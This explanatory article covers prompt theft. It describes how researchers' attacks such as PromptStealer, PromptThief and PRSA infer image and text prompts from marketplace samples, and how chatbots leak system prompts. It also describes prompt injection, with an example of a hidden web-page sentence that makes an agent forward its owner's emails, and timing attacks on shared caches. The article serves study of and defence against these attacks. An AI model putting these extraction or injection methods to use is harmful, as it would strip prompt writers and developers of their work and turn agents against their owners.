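# Prompt Theft from Marketplaces and Hosted AI Applications

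## How prompts are sold and hosted, and what an outsider can see

Prompt theft means taking a prompt, the written instruction that steers a generative AI model, from someone who meant to sell it or keep it hidden. Most of it is either prompt stealing, in which an attacker works backwards from a model's ordinary outputs to an instruction that would produce them, or prompt leaking, in which an attacker gets a chatbot to print its own instructions. Attackers target prompts on sale at online marketplaces and the hidden instructions inside chatbots and agents that developers publish on platforms such as OpenAI's GPT Store.

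### Prompt templates and system prompts

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on all the text before it, including the prompt. In *PRSA*, a study of attacks on commercial prompts, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) write this as y = F(p, x), where F is the model, p the prompt, x the user's input and y the output. Changing p makes the same model do a different job without retraining. Prompts are hard to protect because y depends on p, so anyone who sees y has some evidence about p.

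A prompt template is a reusable instruction with a slot for the user's input. For example, a template might read, "Write an 80-word advertisement for [product] in the voice of a 1950s radio announcer. Admit one drawback and turn it into a joke." The owner, who can read the whole template, replaces [product] with "kettle" or "running shoes" and pastes the text into a chatbot.

A system prompt is an instruction that an application places before every message from the user and normally keeps hidden. An invented example is "You are a maths tutor for twelve-year-olds. Never give the final answer. Ask one guiding question at a time." A pupil who types in a fractions problem gets a question back but never sees the prompt.

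Templates for image models open with a subject, which names what the picture shows, followed by modifiers, which are phrases that set style, lighting or composition. *Prompt Stealing Attacks Against Text-to-Image Generation Models* (Shen, Qu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example whose subject is a cosy enchanted treehouse in an ancient forest and whose modifiers include "diffuse lighting" and "fantasy". Someone who owns this prompt can swap the treehouse for a lighthouse and keep the look. The modifiers take the most work because their effects are hard to predict, so the writer has to try them one after another. The paper mentions a software project whose designers spent around $30 on calls to the image model DALL-E 2 to produce one logo.

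### Marketplaces sell the text

Prompt marketplaces grew out of the labour of writing prompts. A seller uploads a prompt, the marketplace shows shoppers a sample of its output, and a shopper who pays receives the text of the prompt. PromptBase is the best-known marketplace and the one researchers study most. Its listings give a general description, a category such as email or code, the model the prompt is for, and an example of its output. Shoppers usually cannot try a prompt on their own input before paying.

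The sums involved are small. Shen and colleagues found that PromptBase's 50 top sellers sold approximately 45,000 prompts over nine months, around 2022, for an estimated $186,525, or a little over $4 a prompt. The price seems to have changed little since then. *The Prompt Stealing Fallacy*, a 2026 paper by Deng, Li and colleagues, uses $3.99 as the average. The catalogue has grown quickly, though. Yang and colleagues reported over 130,000 prompts in 2025, citing PromptBase's website, and an undated entry in G2's software directory, which misspells the site's name as *Prompbase*, gives a figure of over 310,000. The entry also lists a 20% commission on marketplace sales, which would leave a seller about $3.19 from a $3.99 prompt, and no commission on sales through the seller's own links.

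Estimates for the industry as a whole are much larger. Yang and colleagues cite $374.9 million for "prompt services" in 2024, and Deng and colleagues cite roughly $222 million for "prompt engineering" in 2023, growing by about a third each year. These estimates probably include much more than prompt sales. PromptBase's top sellers took in less than a thousandth of either amount in the nine months that Shen and colleagues examined.

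### Platforms host the application and hide the text

In the other business, developers keep the prompt and sell or give away the use of it. They write a system prompt, attach it to a model and publish the result as a hosted application, a chatbot or agent that other people use through a platform. Poe and Coze are two such platforms, but the most studied is the GPT Store, which OpenAI opened in January 2024, when users had already built millions of custom GPTs, according to Coinspeaker's *OpenAI Launches GPT Store for Custom Chatbots*. A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT configured for one purpose. Besides its instructions, it can contain uploaded reference files, tools such as web search, and connections to outside services. Some custom GPTs are widely used; an educational one called "Math" had passed one million conversations by the time Yang and colleagues tested it.

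The GPT Store will not last much longer in its current form. OpenAI's help page *GPTs in ChatGPT* gives December 11, 2026 as the standard retirement date for custom GPTs, and Blanco (2026), in *Retiro de GPT personalizados*, confirmed on December 2 that the date still stood for all ChatGPT plans. Some organisations' workspaces have until February 2027. Personal accounts can already no longer create or publish new GPTs, and most of the affected Enterprise workspaces can no longer create them either, according to the October 26 entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*. Existing GPTs still work, but they and their public pages will become inaccessible on the retirement date (Digital Matters, *Custom GPT Retirement on December 11*, 2026).

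OpenAI is replacing custom GPTs with plugins. When a creator migrates a GPT, its instructions become a skill, a packaged set of instructions that the model loads for one kind of task, and its files become the plugin's reference files, according to THE Journal's *OpenAI Getting Rid of Custom GPTs and Moving to Plugin Architecture* (2026). ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent Codex share one plugin directory. Migrated plugins start out private, so the public catalogue will not carry over automatically. OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* warns that people who can use a public GPT may not get access to its replacement. Google plans a similar change for Gems, the equivalent feature in Gemini, from March 2027, according to Comms With AI's *Custom GPTs and Gems to Skills*.

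Published measurements of the GPT Store thus describe a product near its end, but the arrangement they tested is more durable. Many companies run their own chatbots outside OpenAI's store, and these also combine a private prompt with a model that strangers can talk to.

### What an outsider can see

On a marketplace, an attacker sees the listing and usually a single sample. For a text prompt, the sample is one input and its output; for an image prompt, it is a picture. The attacker cannot run the prompt on their own inputs. But the listing names the model, and the attacker can usually access it, so they can guess the prompt, run their guess and compare the result with the sample.

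Low prompt prices limit when theft is worthwhile. Deng and colleagues put the cost of one image at about $0.006 on a $30 monthly plan for the image generator Midjourney. At that rate, 665 attempts cost as much as the average prompt, about four dollars, and a rational attacker who expected to need more would buy the prompt. Because stealing one prompt saves so little, theft from a marketplace probably pays mainly for someone who copies many prompts or wants to resell them.

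A hosted application gives an outsider much more to work with because the outsider can converse with it. An attacker can choose the inputs, see each response and adjust the next message. Commercial applications often limit the number of free messages, but even a few chosen inputs can reveal more than one sample picked by the seller. The developer may also have no way of noticing the attack. OpenAI does not let the builder of a GPT view individual conversations, so the builder has no transcript of an attempt to extract the instructions. The attacker also cannot buy the text legitimately, since the developer is not selling it.

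In some settings an outsider sees no relevant text and can only measure how long the service takes to respond. Companies that run language models save money by storing the computations for a stretch of text and reusing them when a later request begins with the same words, which also makes the response start sooner. If customers share this store, an unusually quick response suggests that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning, and an attacker can try to extend the match one guess at a time.

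### Stealing, leaking and injection

Prompt stealing requires only ordinary outputs. An attacker who wants the tutor's system prompt could ask the tutor only maths questions, note that it always replies with a single question and never with a solution, and write an instruction to that effect. The same approach works on a marketplace sample. Prompt leaking aims to make the system prompt itself appear in an answer, so it needs an application that responds to the attacker. A static listing on PromptBase doesn't respond, so it isn't vulnerable to leaking.

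Prompt injection, which people often confuse with leaking, is the technique of writing an input so that the model follows it as an instruction, against what the developer intended. It works, when it does, because the developer's instructions and the user's message reach the model as one stretch of text, with no firm barrier between them. Leaking attacks commonly rely on injection, but injection has many other uses. For example, someone might hide a sentence in a web page so that an AI agent reading the page forwards its owner's emails, which doesn't involve stealing a prompt.

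Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) make the same distinction in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute. They sort attacks by technique, listing prompt stealing under its own heading and system prompt extraction under prompt injection, alongside the misuse of connected services. They also note that MITRE ATLAS, a widely used catalogue of attacks on AI systems, had an entry for extracting system prompts but none for prompt stealing. Usage varies, however, and Yang and colleagues, for instance, use "prompt leakage" for any unauthorised disclosure of a prompt's workings, whether by stealing or by leaking.

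Many developers add a defensive instruction to the system prompt, telling the model not to reveal the prompt. This may help against leaking, but it does little against stealing, because the tutor still has to tutor, and each reply is a sample of how it works.

### What counts as recovering a prompt

When researchers report that they recovered a prompt, they can mean its wording, its meaning or its function. Wording is the natural standard for leaking, where a successful attack prints the original more or less verbatim. To compare meaning, researchers typically use a model that turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with related content get vectors pointing in similar directions. They then compute the cosine of the angle between the two vectors and count a value near 1 as a close match.

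A stolen prompt has the same function as the target prompt, the original the attacker wants, if it makes the model produce the same kind of output. Yang and colleagues call this functional consistency. In their formulation, the attacker has a sample input x and its output y, and looks for the stolen prompt p that maximises M(F(p, x), y), where F is the model and M measures how similar two outputs are in meaning, grammar and structure.

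A stolen prompt can meet one of these standards and fail another. A copy of the tutor's system prompt that omits only the sentence "Never give the final answer" might well score high on text similarity, but a tutor running on it may give the pupil the answer. An instruction to "coach a class of twelve-year-olds in arithmetic, replying only with a single hint phrased as a question" shares few words with the original and would do nearly the same job. Deng and colleagues found that stolen image prompts that closely resembled the original text did not always produce a similar picture. In their view, common measures miss small modifiers that have a large effect on the image.

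Matching the sample also doesn't show that a stolen prompt has the same function as the original. People buy these prompts to use them repeatedly, so a copy has to work on other inputs too. If the sample for the radio-announcer template advertises a kettle, a stolen prompt that asks for a funny 1950s radio advertisement about a kettle that whistles too loudly would reproduce the sample very well, but would be useless to someone selling shoes. When Yang and colleagues asked a language model to infer a prompt from one input and its output, it made this kind of mistake, even when told to keep the prompt general. It also missed details of what the original asked for. To rule out such copies, Deng and colleagues require that a stolen image prompt still give the right style after the attacker changes the subject.

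A copy that passes this harder test can be enough for a competitor, because customers judge a prompt by its output and have no reason to care about its wording. The competitor can list the stolen prompt as a new product or build a rival chatbot around it, without repeating the trial and error behind the original. Different wording may even help the competitor, since the original author has no matching text to point to. Under marketplace terms, as Shen and colleagues describe them, prompts remain the intellectual property of their writers. But whether the law protects a prompt is a separate question, which the company OpenEvidence took to court over an extracted system prompt.

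A functional copy of a hosted application's prompt is less useful to an attacker than a functional copy of a template. The template's text is the whole product, but much of a chatbot's value may come from reference files or a connection to the developer's database, which a copy of the instructions doesn't include. A system prompt can also contain details that never come up in ordinary conversation, such as a rule for a rare situation or the name of an unannounced product. An attacker who wants those details needs the prompt's actual text.

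## PromptStealer and PromptThief: recovering the prompt behind a sample image

Shen and colleagues were the first to measure how much of an image prompt an attacker can work out from the sample picture in a marketplace listing. They released their attack, PromptStealer, in 2023 and published the final version in 2024, and later researchers still compare their attacks with it. In August 2026, Deng and colleagues published a re-test, which found that PromptStealer recovers the words of a prompt better than the look of the picture. They also built a stronger attack, PromptThief, which generates trial images as it searches.

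### PromptStealer: a caption and a list of style phrases

Shen and colleagues first collected prompts and the resulting images from Lexica, a public gallery of images made with the open image model Stable Diffusion. They took 5,000 prompts and used Lexica's search interface to find the 50 prompts most similar to each. This gave 250,000 prompt-image pairs, 61,467 of which remained after they removed duplicates and unusable images. They split each prompt at its commas and treated the first piece as the subject and the rest as modifiers.

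The average prompt was 237 characters long, and the subject took up only 56 of them. The rest was modifiers, about 11 per prompt. Users had written 77,616 different modifiers, but only 7,672 of these appeared more than ten times. "Artstation", a site where professional artists show their work, occurred 46,357 times, and the name of the fantasy illustrator Greg Rutkowski occurred 11,552 times. A fairly short list of phrases therefore covers most of what people write, which helps an attacker.

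PromptStealer has two parts, which work on the target picture separately. The subject generator is BLIP, a captioning model that Shen and colleagues trained further on the Lexica images and their subjects. An ordinary captioning model tends to be too generic, writing "a dog" where the prompt specified a terrier. The modifier detector is a classifier that scores each of the 7,672 common modifiers from 0 to 1 and selects those above 0.6. PromptStealer joins the caption and the selected modifiers with commas to form the stolen prompt. For one picture from a marketplace, the caption correctly included a lighthouse and a stormy sea, and the detector correctly selected "highly detailed" and "pixar". The process takes about a second and never runs the image model.

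Shen and colleagues trained PromptStealer on 80% of the pairs and tested it on the rest. The best competitor was CLIP Interrogator, an open-source tool that starts from a caption and adds phrases as long as they improve the match with the picture. It measures the match with CLIP, a model that turns pictures and text into comparable vectors. PromptStealer's prompts were much closer to the originals in wording, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 against 0.52 for CLIP Interrogator. It also recovered far more of the exact modifiers. The number of modifiers shared by the recovered and original prompts, divided by the number of distinct modifiers across the two, was 0.43 against 0.01.

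The images differed much less, with a similarity to the targets of 0.80 for PromptStealer and 0.77 for CLIP Interrogator. Human raters saw a bigger gap, giving PromptStealer 4.45 out of 5 and CLIP Interrogator 2.95, but they judged images for only ten targets. On ten prompts from real marketplaces, PromptStealer's overlap in modifiers fell to 0.22. Its image similarity of 0.83 was the same as that of a captioning model trained on the Lexica data, though raters still preferred PromptStealer.

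An attacker can easily fix some errors. PromptStealer described a picture of the comics character Jughead Jones as "a young man", which anyone who recognised him could correct by hand. A missing style phrase is harder to notice among thousands of possibilities. PromptStealer also depends on the image model behind its training data. When Shen and colleagues moved from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 2.0, the similarity in wording fell from 0.63 to 0.53. In a few trials on Midjourney and DALL-E 2, PromptStealer found phrases such as "octane render" and "volumetric lighting" but couldn't reliably identify the artists.

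Shen and colleagues estimated PromptBase's sales to show that such theft could matter commercially. From the totals PromptBase disclosed for each seller, they estimated about 100 sales a month for each of the top 50 sellers. The estimate doesn't show what an ordinary seller earned.

### Similar words, different pictures

Deng and colleagues drew 1,000 image-prompt pairs at random from the Lexica data and ran eight existing methods on them. Two were black-box attacks designed for stealing prompts: PromptStealer and DI-FT, which trains a model to write prompts that share word sequences with the originals. Three were general tools that an attacker could use without any training: BLIP, CLIP Interrogator and GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that can describe pictures. The other three need access to the image model's internals.

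PromptStealer and DI-FT recovered the wording of prompts better than the general tools did, but the images generated from their prompts were not statistically significantly closer to the originals, either overall or in style. Deng and colleagues conclude that most of the extra words these attacks recover have little effect on the image.

An earlier test on a newer image model gave a similar result. *PROMPTMINER* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 50 Lexica prompts with FLUX.1 dev, an open model from 2024. PromptStealer scored higher than GPT-4o on wording (0.600 versus 0.535) but lower on image similarity (0.788 versus 0.866). PromptStealer seems to have learned how Lexica's users write prompts, which helps it guess their words more than it helps it reproduce their pictures.

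However, the 2026 paper by Deng and colleagues is wrong to say that PromptStealer recovers only 9.88% of modifiers. In Shen and colleagues' paper, 9.88% is the share of distinct modifiers that were common enough for the detector to learn. The overlap of 0.43 is a better guide to how many modifiers PromptStealer recovers.

### Style Similarity and Prompt Significance

Part of the problem was how researchers had measured success. One common measure compares the stolen prompt with the picture it produces. It doesn't use the original prompt or picture, so a stolen prompt can score well merely because the image model followed it. On Lexica, Deng and colleagues found that this measure had a near-zero or negative correlation with the measures that do use the originals.

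They recommend two other measures. One is Style Similarity, taken from earlier work, which is the cosine similarity between two pictures' style vectors. The vectors come from a model trained to capture colour, texture and artistic manner but not subject matter. Charcoal drawings of a horse and a bridge should therefore score highly, though their ordinary image similarity might be low.

Prompt Significance, which is their own, combines the wording and the picture in one number:

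PS = T × (S_stolen − S_unrelated) / (S_repeat − S_unrelated)

T is the similarity between the original and stolen prompts. Each S is the similarity between the target picture and another picture, which comes from the stolen prompt for S_stolen and from another run of the original prompt for S_repeat. S_unrelated is the average for 100 unrelated prompts.

The fraction adjusts for the narrow range of raw image similarity. Two unrelated pictures score well above zero, and even the original prompt doesn't reproduce its picture exactly, because the image model starts from random noise each time. The fraction is 0 if the stolen prompt does no better than an unrelated one and 1 if it does as well as the original.

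Suppose that unrelated pictures score 0.50 against the target, a picture from rerunning the original prompt scores 0.90, and the stolen prompt's picture scores 0.80. The fraction is (0.80 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.75. If the wording similarity is 0.70, Prompt Significance is 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.525. If the stolen prompt's picture had scored 0.60, a quarter lower, the fraction would be 0.25 and Prompt Significance would be 0.175, two-thirds lower.

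These are Deng and colleagues' averages on Lexica with Stable Diffusion 1.4:

| Method | Wording | Image similarity | Style Similarity | Prompt Significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| CLIP Interrogator | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| DI-FT | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| PromptStealer | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| PromptThief | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

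Prompt Significance includes similarity in wording as a factor, so a stolen prompt that produces the right picture in different words scores lower, even though it may suit a competitor very well. For example, CLIP Interrogator reproduces style slightly better than PromptStealer but has a lower Prompt Significance because its wording is further from the original. Style Similarity is probably more useful for someone who only wants the look of the picture.

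### Why a picture doesn't give back its prompt

The general tools and the two older black-box attacks all work in roughly the same way. They turn the image into an embedding, a vector that summarises it, and then turn the embedding into text, losing information at both steps.

The first step compresses the picture into a short list of numbers, called an embedding, and which details survive depends on how the encoder was trained. CLIP was trained on captioned pictures, and captions mostly name objects. A caption might mention a woman at a window but not that the light is cold and comes from the left. In the second step, a language model writes text that fits the embedding, but many prompts fit about equally well, so the model tends to produce common phrases. It may write "cinematic lighting" where the original prompt described a particular lamp in a particular corner.

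This process never checks what image the model would generate from the stolen prompt. PromptStealer and DI-FT improve the second step by learning from real prompts, but they are trained to match text, so a phrase that barely affects the image can count as much as one that transforms it.

Deng and colleagues define this idea precisely as token contribution, C(X) = H(M) − H(M₋ₓ), where M is the picture made from the full prompt, M₋ₓ is the picture made without the phrase X, and H scores picture quality. If removing "8k" barely changes the score, "8k" contributes little. Removing an artist's name could lower the score a great deal. Their analysis of the image model shows that removing a phrase eliminates its own influence and also causes the model to redistribute its attention among the remaining phrases. The same modifier can therefore matter much more in one prompt than in another.

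Access to the image model's internals isn't enough by itself to recover the prompt. Two of the methods in the re-test, PEZ and PH2P, search for a vector that would make the model reproduce the picture, then look for real words with similar vectors. But the nearest words may not have the same effect, and the resulting prompts are often gibberish. A third method, Textual Inversion, keeps the vector instead of converting it into words, so it doesn't produce a readable prompt that someone could edit and resell. It matched PromptThief's Style Similarity of 0.63 but needed over 2,000 queries per picture.

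An attack that does generate trial images must also account for random noise. Each image starts from noise determined by a number called the seed. Mächtle, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Pirates Need a Map*, used 1,000 prompts to compare the effect of changing one modifier with the effect of changing only the seed. The median visual difference, measured by LPIPS, was about 0.4 after changing a modifier and about 0.7 after changing the seed. The correct prompt with the wrong seed may therefore produce an image that looks less like the target than a slightly wrong prompt with the right seed would.

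Mächtle and colleagues respond by recovering the seed. Many popular programs for running image models allow only about 4.3 billion seeds, few enough to try them all. On images from the sharing site CivitAI, the method could recover about 95% of seeds, taking 140 minutes for each. It requires the image model's own encoder, so an attacker can use it on images from open models such as Stable Diffusion but not on images from Midjourney. PromptThief instead scores its trial images on style, which probably changes less from seed to seed than layout does.

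### PromptThief's three stages

PromptThief starts from LLaVA-1.5, an open seven-billion-parameter model that takes images as input and generates text. In the first stage, the warm-up, Deng and colleagues train it on images from Lexica to generate each image's original prompt, one token at a time. After three passes through the data, it can produce a plausible prompt for a new image.

The second stage uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model to favor outputs that earn higher rewards. The model writes a group of prompts for each picture. The reward for each prompt gives equal weight to its similarity in meaning to the original prompt and its overlap with the original's tokens, the small pieces into which the model divides text. Deng and colleagues added token overlap to stabilize training, which had been unstable when they rewarded only similarity in meaning.

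Training compares each attempt with the rest of its group. If four attempts earn 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.14. The best attempt is 1.4 standard deviations above the average and the worst is 1.4 below, so training makes prompts like the best more likely and prompts like the worst less likely. Another term in the calculation keeps the model from drifting too far from what it learned in the warm-up. This stage runs for 30 passes and never calls the image model, which keeps the amount of computation manageable.

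In the third stage, the search, the attacker queries the image model that made the target picture for the first time. PromptThief runs its trained model on the target ten times, and each run produces a subject and several modifiers. It generates an image for each candidate subject and keeps the subject whose image has the highest Style Similarity to the target. It then accepts any modifier that appeared in more than half of the runs. It tries the others one by one, starting with the most frequent, and generates an image after each addition to check whether the style is closer to the target's. The search stops when the prompt reaches 77 tokens, the most that Stable Diffusion 1.4 accepts, and usually takes between 30 and 67 images.

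Deng and colleagues also tested PromptThief with some stages switched off. The untrained model had a Prompt Significance of 0.13. The warm-up raised this to 0.19, and adding reinforcement learning raised it to 0.31, still below PromptStealer's 0.37. Using the search with the untrained model gave 0.30. Only the full combination reached 0.53, so the attack needs both a model that proposes good phrases and a way to test them on the real image generator.

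### How well PromptThief works

On Lexica, PromptThief and PromptStealer both score 0.69 on wording similarity, so PromptThief's lead in Prompt Significance, 0.53 against 0.37, comes from the images. Some of this lead may reflect how Deng and colleagues designed the test, because PromptThief trains on wording similarity and searches for high Style Similarity, and the evaluation uses the same measures. Ordinary image similarity is a fairer measure because PromptThief doesn't directly optimise it. PromptThief still has a large lead there, scoring 0.89 against 0.77 for the best older method.

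PromptThief's training data may have included its test data. Deng and colleagues say that they trained on 61,467 Lexica pairs and tested on 12,293. But 61,467 is the size of Shen and colleagues' whole dataset, and 12,293 is the fifth that Shen and colleagues reserved for testing. This may be an error in the description. If it isn't, PromptThief was trained on the test pictures and their prompts, and its Lexica scores are too high.

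The marketplace tests avoid this problem and are closer to the real threat. Deng and colleagues obtained ten prompts from sites such as PromptBase and PromptHero. With Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the image model, PromptThief scored 0.47 on Prompt Significance, and the best older method, PromptStealer, scored 0.27. With DALL-E 3, a commercial model with secret internals, PromptThief scored 0.61 and the best older method, CLIP Interrogator, scored 0.38. Style Similarity with DALL-E 3 was 0.70 against 0.53. These differences are big, but one or two unusual prompts out of ten could shift the averages considerably.

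The attacker also does better with the same image model as the seller. When Deng and colleagues ran the search on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used the stolen prompts in DALL-E 3, Prompt Significance dropped to 0.33. It was 0.38 when they searched on DALL-E 3 and used the prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Marketplaces usually name the model, so this is a minor obstacle for now, but it would become a bigger one if the provider replaced the model after the seller made the sample.

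To test whether stolen prompts can be reused for other subjects, Deng and colleagues replaced the subject of each one with "young wife", "young husband" or "elderly man" and measured Style Similarity again. PromptThief's score fell from 0.63 to between 0.51 and 0.53, and PromptStealer's fell from 0.46 to between 0.22 and 0.27. Shen and colleagues had reported, based on two examples they judged by eye, that PromptStealer's prompts adapt well to new subjects.

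PromptThief's advantage here comes mostly from its higher starting score. CLIP Interrogator fell from 0.50 to between 0.41 and 0.43, which is proportionally no larger a drop than PromptThief's. The test is also narrow, since all three new subjects are people. That may well suit someone who bought a portrait prompt, but a buyer of a general "watercolour" template would also want subjects such as teapots and harbours.

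A single picture may be too little evidence for a reusable template. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Prompt Template Stealing for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) distinguishes recovering the prompt for one image from extracting a template from several images in the same style. With several images, an attacker can see what stays constant as the subject changes. In a simpler version, Shen and colleagues gave PromptStealer several pictures from the same prompt and pooled the modifiers it found. Similarity in wording rose from 0.70 to 0.77, and image similarity from 0.80 to 0.83.

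PromptThief does worst on realistic photographs. Their prompts often describe the light in detail, and PromptThief tends to replace the description with something like "cinematic lighting". In one failure, it lost the details of a bed and of the light from a window, and in another, it left out a background bookshelf and the light around it. The stolen prompts kept the main subject, but the new pictures lost the atmosphere that made the originals convincing. Prompts for photographs are therefore somewhat less vulnerable to this attack than prompts for fantasy illustrations.

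### When stealing is cheaper than buying

PromptThief needs 30 to 67 trial images to steal a prompt. At $0.006 each, they cost between $0.18 and $0.40, and Deng and colleagues give $0.27 as the average cost of a theft. Buying an average prompt costs $3.99, enough to generate 665 trial images.

The attacker must first train the model, which takes about 200 hours on a rented graphics processor and costs $357. Each theft then saves $3.72 ($3.99 − $0.27), so the training pays for itself after about 96 prompts. Few people want to buy that many image prompts for their own use. Deng and colleagues have also withdrawn their public attack code and share it only with verified researchers, so a thief would probably have to rebuild it. The $357 doesn't include that labour.

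The $0.006 figure is also optimistic. The $30 Midjourney plan behind it includes 15 hours of fast generation, which yields 900 images at a minute each. The plan also allows unlimited slow generation, and Deng and colleagues assume that the attacker runs it day and night at ten minutes per image, which adds 4,320. Dividing $30 by 5,220 images gives a little under $0.006 each. An attacker who used only the fast images would pay about $0.033 for each and could generate only about 120 before spending as much as the prompt costs. PromptThief would still fit within this budget, but an average theft would cost around $1.50, and the break-even point would rise to about 144 prompts. An attacker who wanted only one prompt would still have to pay for the whole month.

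A thief who resells stolen prompts would earn about $3.19 a sale after PromptBase's commission, so 112 sales would cover the cost of training. Shen and colleagues estimated that PromptBase's top sellers averaged about 100 sales a month. A thief's copies might sell much more slowly because they are imperfect and compete with the originals, but one stolen prompt can be sold many times.

An attacker can also avoid paying for trial images by testing guesses on a free image model running on their own computer. *Towards Effective Prompt Stealing Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Prometheus, an attack that does this and needs no training. It collects candidate phrases from hundreds of captions of the target picture and from a list of common modifiers, adds them one at a time, and keeps those that bring the local model's image closer to the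 target. The default limit is 200 trial images, which take only computing time, so the 665-image budget doesn't constrain an attack like this.

Zhao and colleagues tested Prometheus on 24 marketplace pictures that sellers had made with Midjourney, DALL-E, Leonardo.ai and Stable Diffusion. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 as the local model, it succeeded on 62.5% of them, against 37.5% for PromptStealer. Success meant a text similarity above 0.8, which doesn't guarantee similar pictures, but Prometheus also led on image similarity, with 0.901 against 0.854 for GPT-4o and 0.781 for PromptStealer. Using a different image model from the seller's evidently didn't ruin the attack, although Deng and colleagues' transfer test suggests that it makes the attack somewhat less effective.

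### Results on newer image models

PromptThief's results are for Stable Diffusion 1.4 (2022) and DALL-E 3 (2023), which are several generations old. Other researchers have tested alternative prompt-stealing methods, but not PromptThief, on FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, both from 2024.

Li and colleagues' attack, PromptMiner, also learns from trial images. It first uses reinforcement learning to find a good description of the picture's subject. It then makes many small edits, such as rephrasing the subject or changing the lighting, and keeps the versions whose images come closest to the target. About 100 images per phase are enough, so the two phases together would cost $1.20 at $0.006 an image. On Lexica prompts with FLUX.1 dev, PromptMiner reached an image similarity of 0.921, compared with 0.866 for GPT-4o.

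That comparison favours PromptMiner because it uses the CLIP score, which PromptMiner optimises. Mallick, Khoshnoodi and Bargal (2026) make this criticism in *PROVE*, and Li and colleagues' own figures support it. In a test on 50 pictures from unknown image models, PromptMiner led clearly on the CLIP score, with 0.863 against 0.803 for the next best method. On LPIPS, which it doesn't optimise, it scored almost the same as GPT-4o (0.622 against 0.627).

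PROVE uses no training and no trial images. A vision-language model, which takes images as input and writes text, lists the objects in the picture, and a detector locates them. The model then describes each object separately. PROVE keeps a description such as "a red velvet armchair" only if, according to CLIP, it fits that part of the picture about as well as the plain word "armchair". PROVE gets the number and positions of objects from the detector's boxes and combines everything into a prompt. It omits artists' names by design.

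Mallick and colleagues compared the methods on 100 Lexica prompts, using an image-similarity score based on DINO, a vision model that learned without captions. With FLUX.1 dev, PROVE scored 0.741 and PromptMiner 0.742, compared with 0.621 for asking a vision-language model to describe the picture. PROVE's prompts scored only 0.470 for similarity to the original wording, so it approximated the pictures without recovering much of the original text.

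With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, however, the simple description scored 0.627, ahead of PROVE at 0.611 and PromptMiner at 0.596. Li and colleagues' results also suggest that plain description has become more effective. On Lexica prompts, GPT-4o's image similarity rose from 0.794 with Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 0.866 with FLUX.1 dev, while PromptStealer's rose only from 0.762 to 0.788. One likely reason is that newer image models follow full sentences better and depend less on strings of phrases such as "artstation, 8k". If so, a casual thief may be able to produce fairly similar images by asking an ordinary chatbot to describe the sample, which cost Deng and colleagues about four cents a picture with GPT-4o.

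## PRSA: inferring a text prompt from one sample on PromptBase

PRSA is an attack that infers a text prompt from the single example in the prompt's marketplace listing. Yang and colleagues tested it on 360 prompts they bought from PromptBase and presented it at USENIX Security in August 2025. By their definition of success, it made working copies of 31.7% of the prompts for GPT-3.5 and 46.1% of those for GPT-4, OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023. The best earlier methods reached 8.3% and 17.8%.

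The listing includes the sample's input, so the attacker knows what filled the template's slot but still has to work out which parts of the output come from that input and which from the template.

### An earlier attack on questions and answers

Sha and Zhang (2024), in *Prompt Stealing Attacks Against Large Language Models*, made the first attempt to steal text prompts from a model's answers. After surveying ten frequent ChatGPT users, they sorted prompts into three types: direct questions, role-based prompts (which ask the model to play a part, such as a film critic), and in-context prompts (which include worked examples). Their attack uses a classifier to predict the prompt's type from the answer. For role-based prompts, a second classifier picks one of 15 roles, and for in-context prompts, another estimates the number of examples. The attack then uses ChatGPT to infer the question from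 the answer, and adds the predicted role or newly generated examples.

Sha and Zhang trained the classifiers on 500 questions from a public dataset. On ChatGPT's answers to other questions from that dataset, the attack identified the type of prompt 83% of the time and the role 73% of the time. For direct questions, the guess had a cosine similarity of 0.83 to the original. A guess can score well on this measure and still have a different meaning from the original. In one example, the user had asked where film-makers find newborn babies, and the attack guessed a question about how films portray them.

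The role classifier reached 73% accuracy when Sha and Zhang matched each role to the topic of the question. When they assigned roles at random, accuracy fell to 9%, barely above the 7% expected from chance. The classifier had apparently learned which role suits a topic, and could detect little of the role's effect on the answer. For in-context prompts, the invented examples reduced the similarity between the new and original answers from 0.71 to 0.52, so the attacker would have done better with the guessed question alone.

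Sha and Zhang argued that researchers should judge a stolen prompt mainly by how similar its answers are to those of the original. Yang and colleagues develop this idea in their measure of functional consistency. But Sha and Zhang's test prompts were complete questions, so a good guess had to include the subject of the answer. In a marketplace template, the subject belongs in the slot, so a guess that includes it is wrong.

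### The attacker's goal

The attacker wants the prompt whose output on the sample input x is most similar to the sample output y. Yang and colleagues write this as p* = argmax M(F(p, x), y).

A single sample makes this hard because the attacker can't tell which of its features the template requires and which are accidental. For example, the radio-announcer template from earlier asks for an 80-word advertisement. An attacker who sees one 80-word sample can't tell whether the template sets the length or the model happened to stop there. A second sample of the same length would make a rule much more likely. When Yang and colleagues gave PRSA up to three samples per prompt, its scores rose, and most of the improvement came from the second sample.

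The guess also tends to include details from the sample's own input. In the paper's main example, the template asks for advertising copy for a [product], with colloquial language, an attractive title, emoji and relevant tags. The sample input is "Mobile Phone". When the researchers showed GPT-3.5 the sample and asked for the prompt, it proposed a request for engaging advertising copy for a mobile phone. GPT-4 proposed an advertisement for a high-end smartphone, aimed at people looking to upgrade. Both guesses leave out the colloquial language, title, emoji and tags, and both would produce a phone advertisement even for someone selling a different product.

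PRSA deals with these problems in separate phases. The generation phase tries to recover the missing instructions, and the pruning phase removes the phone.

### Generation: learning what to look for

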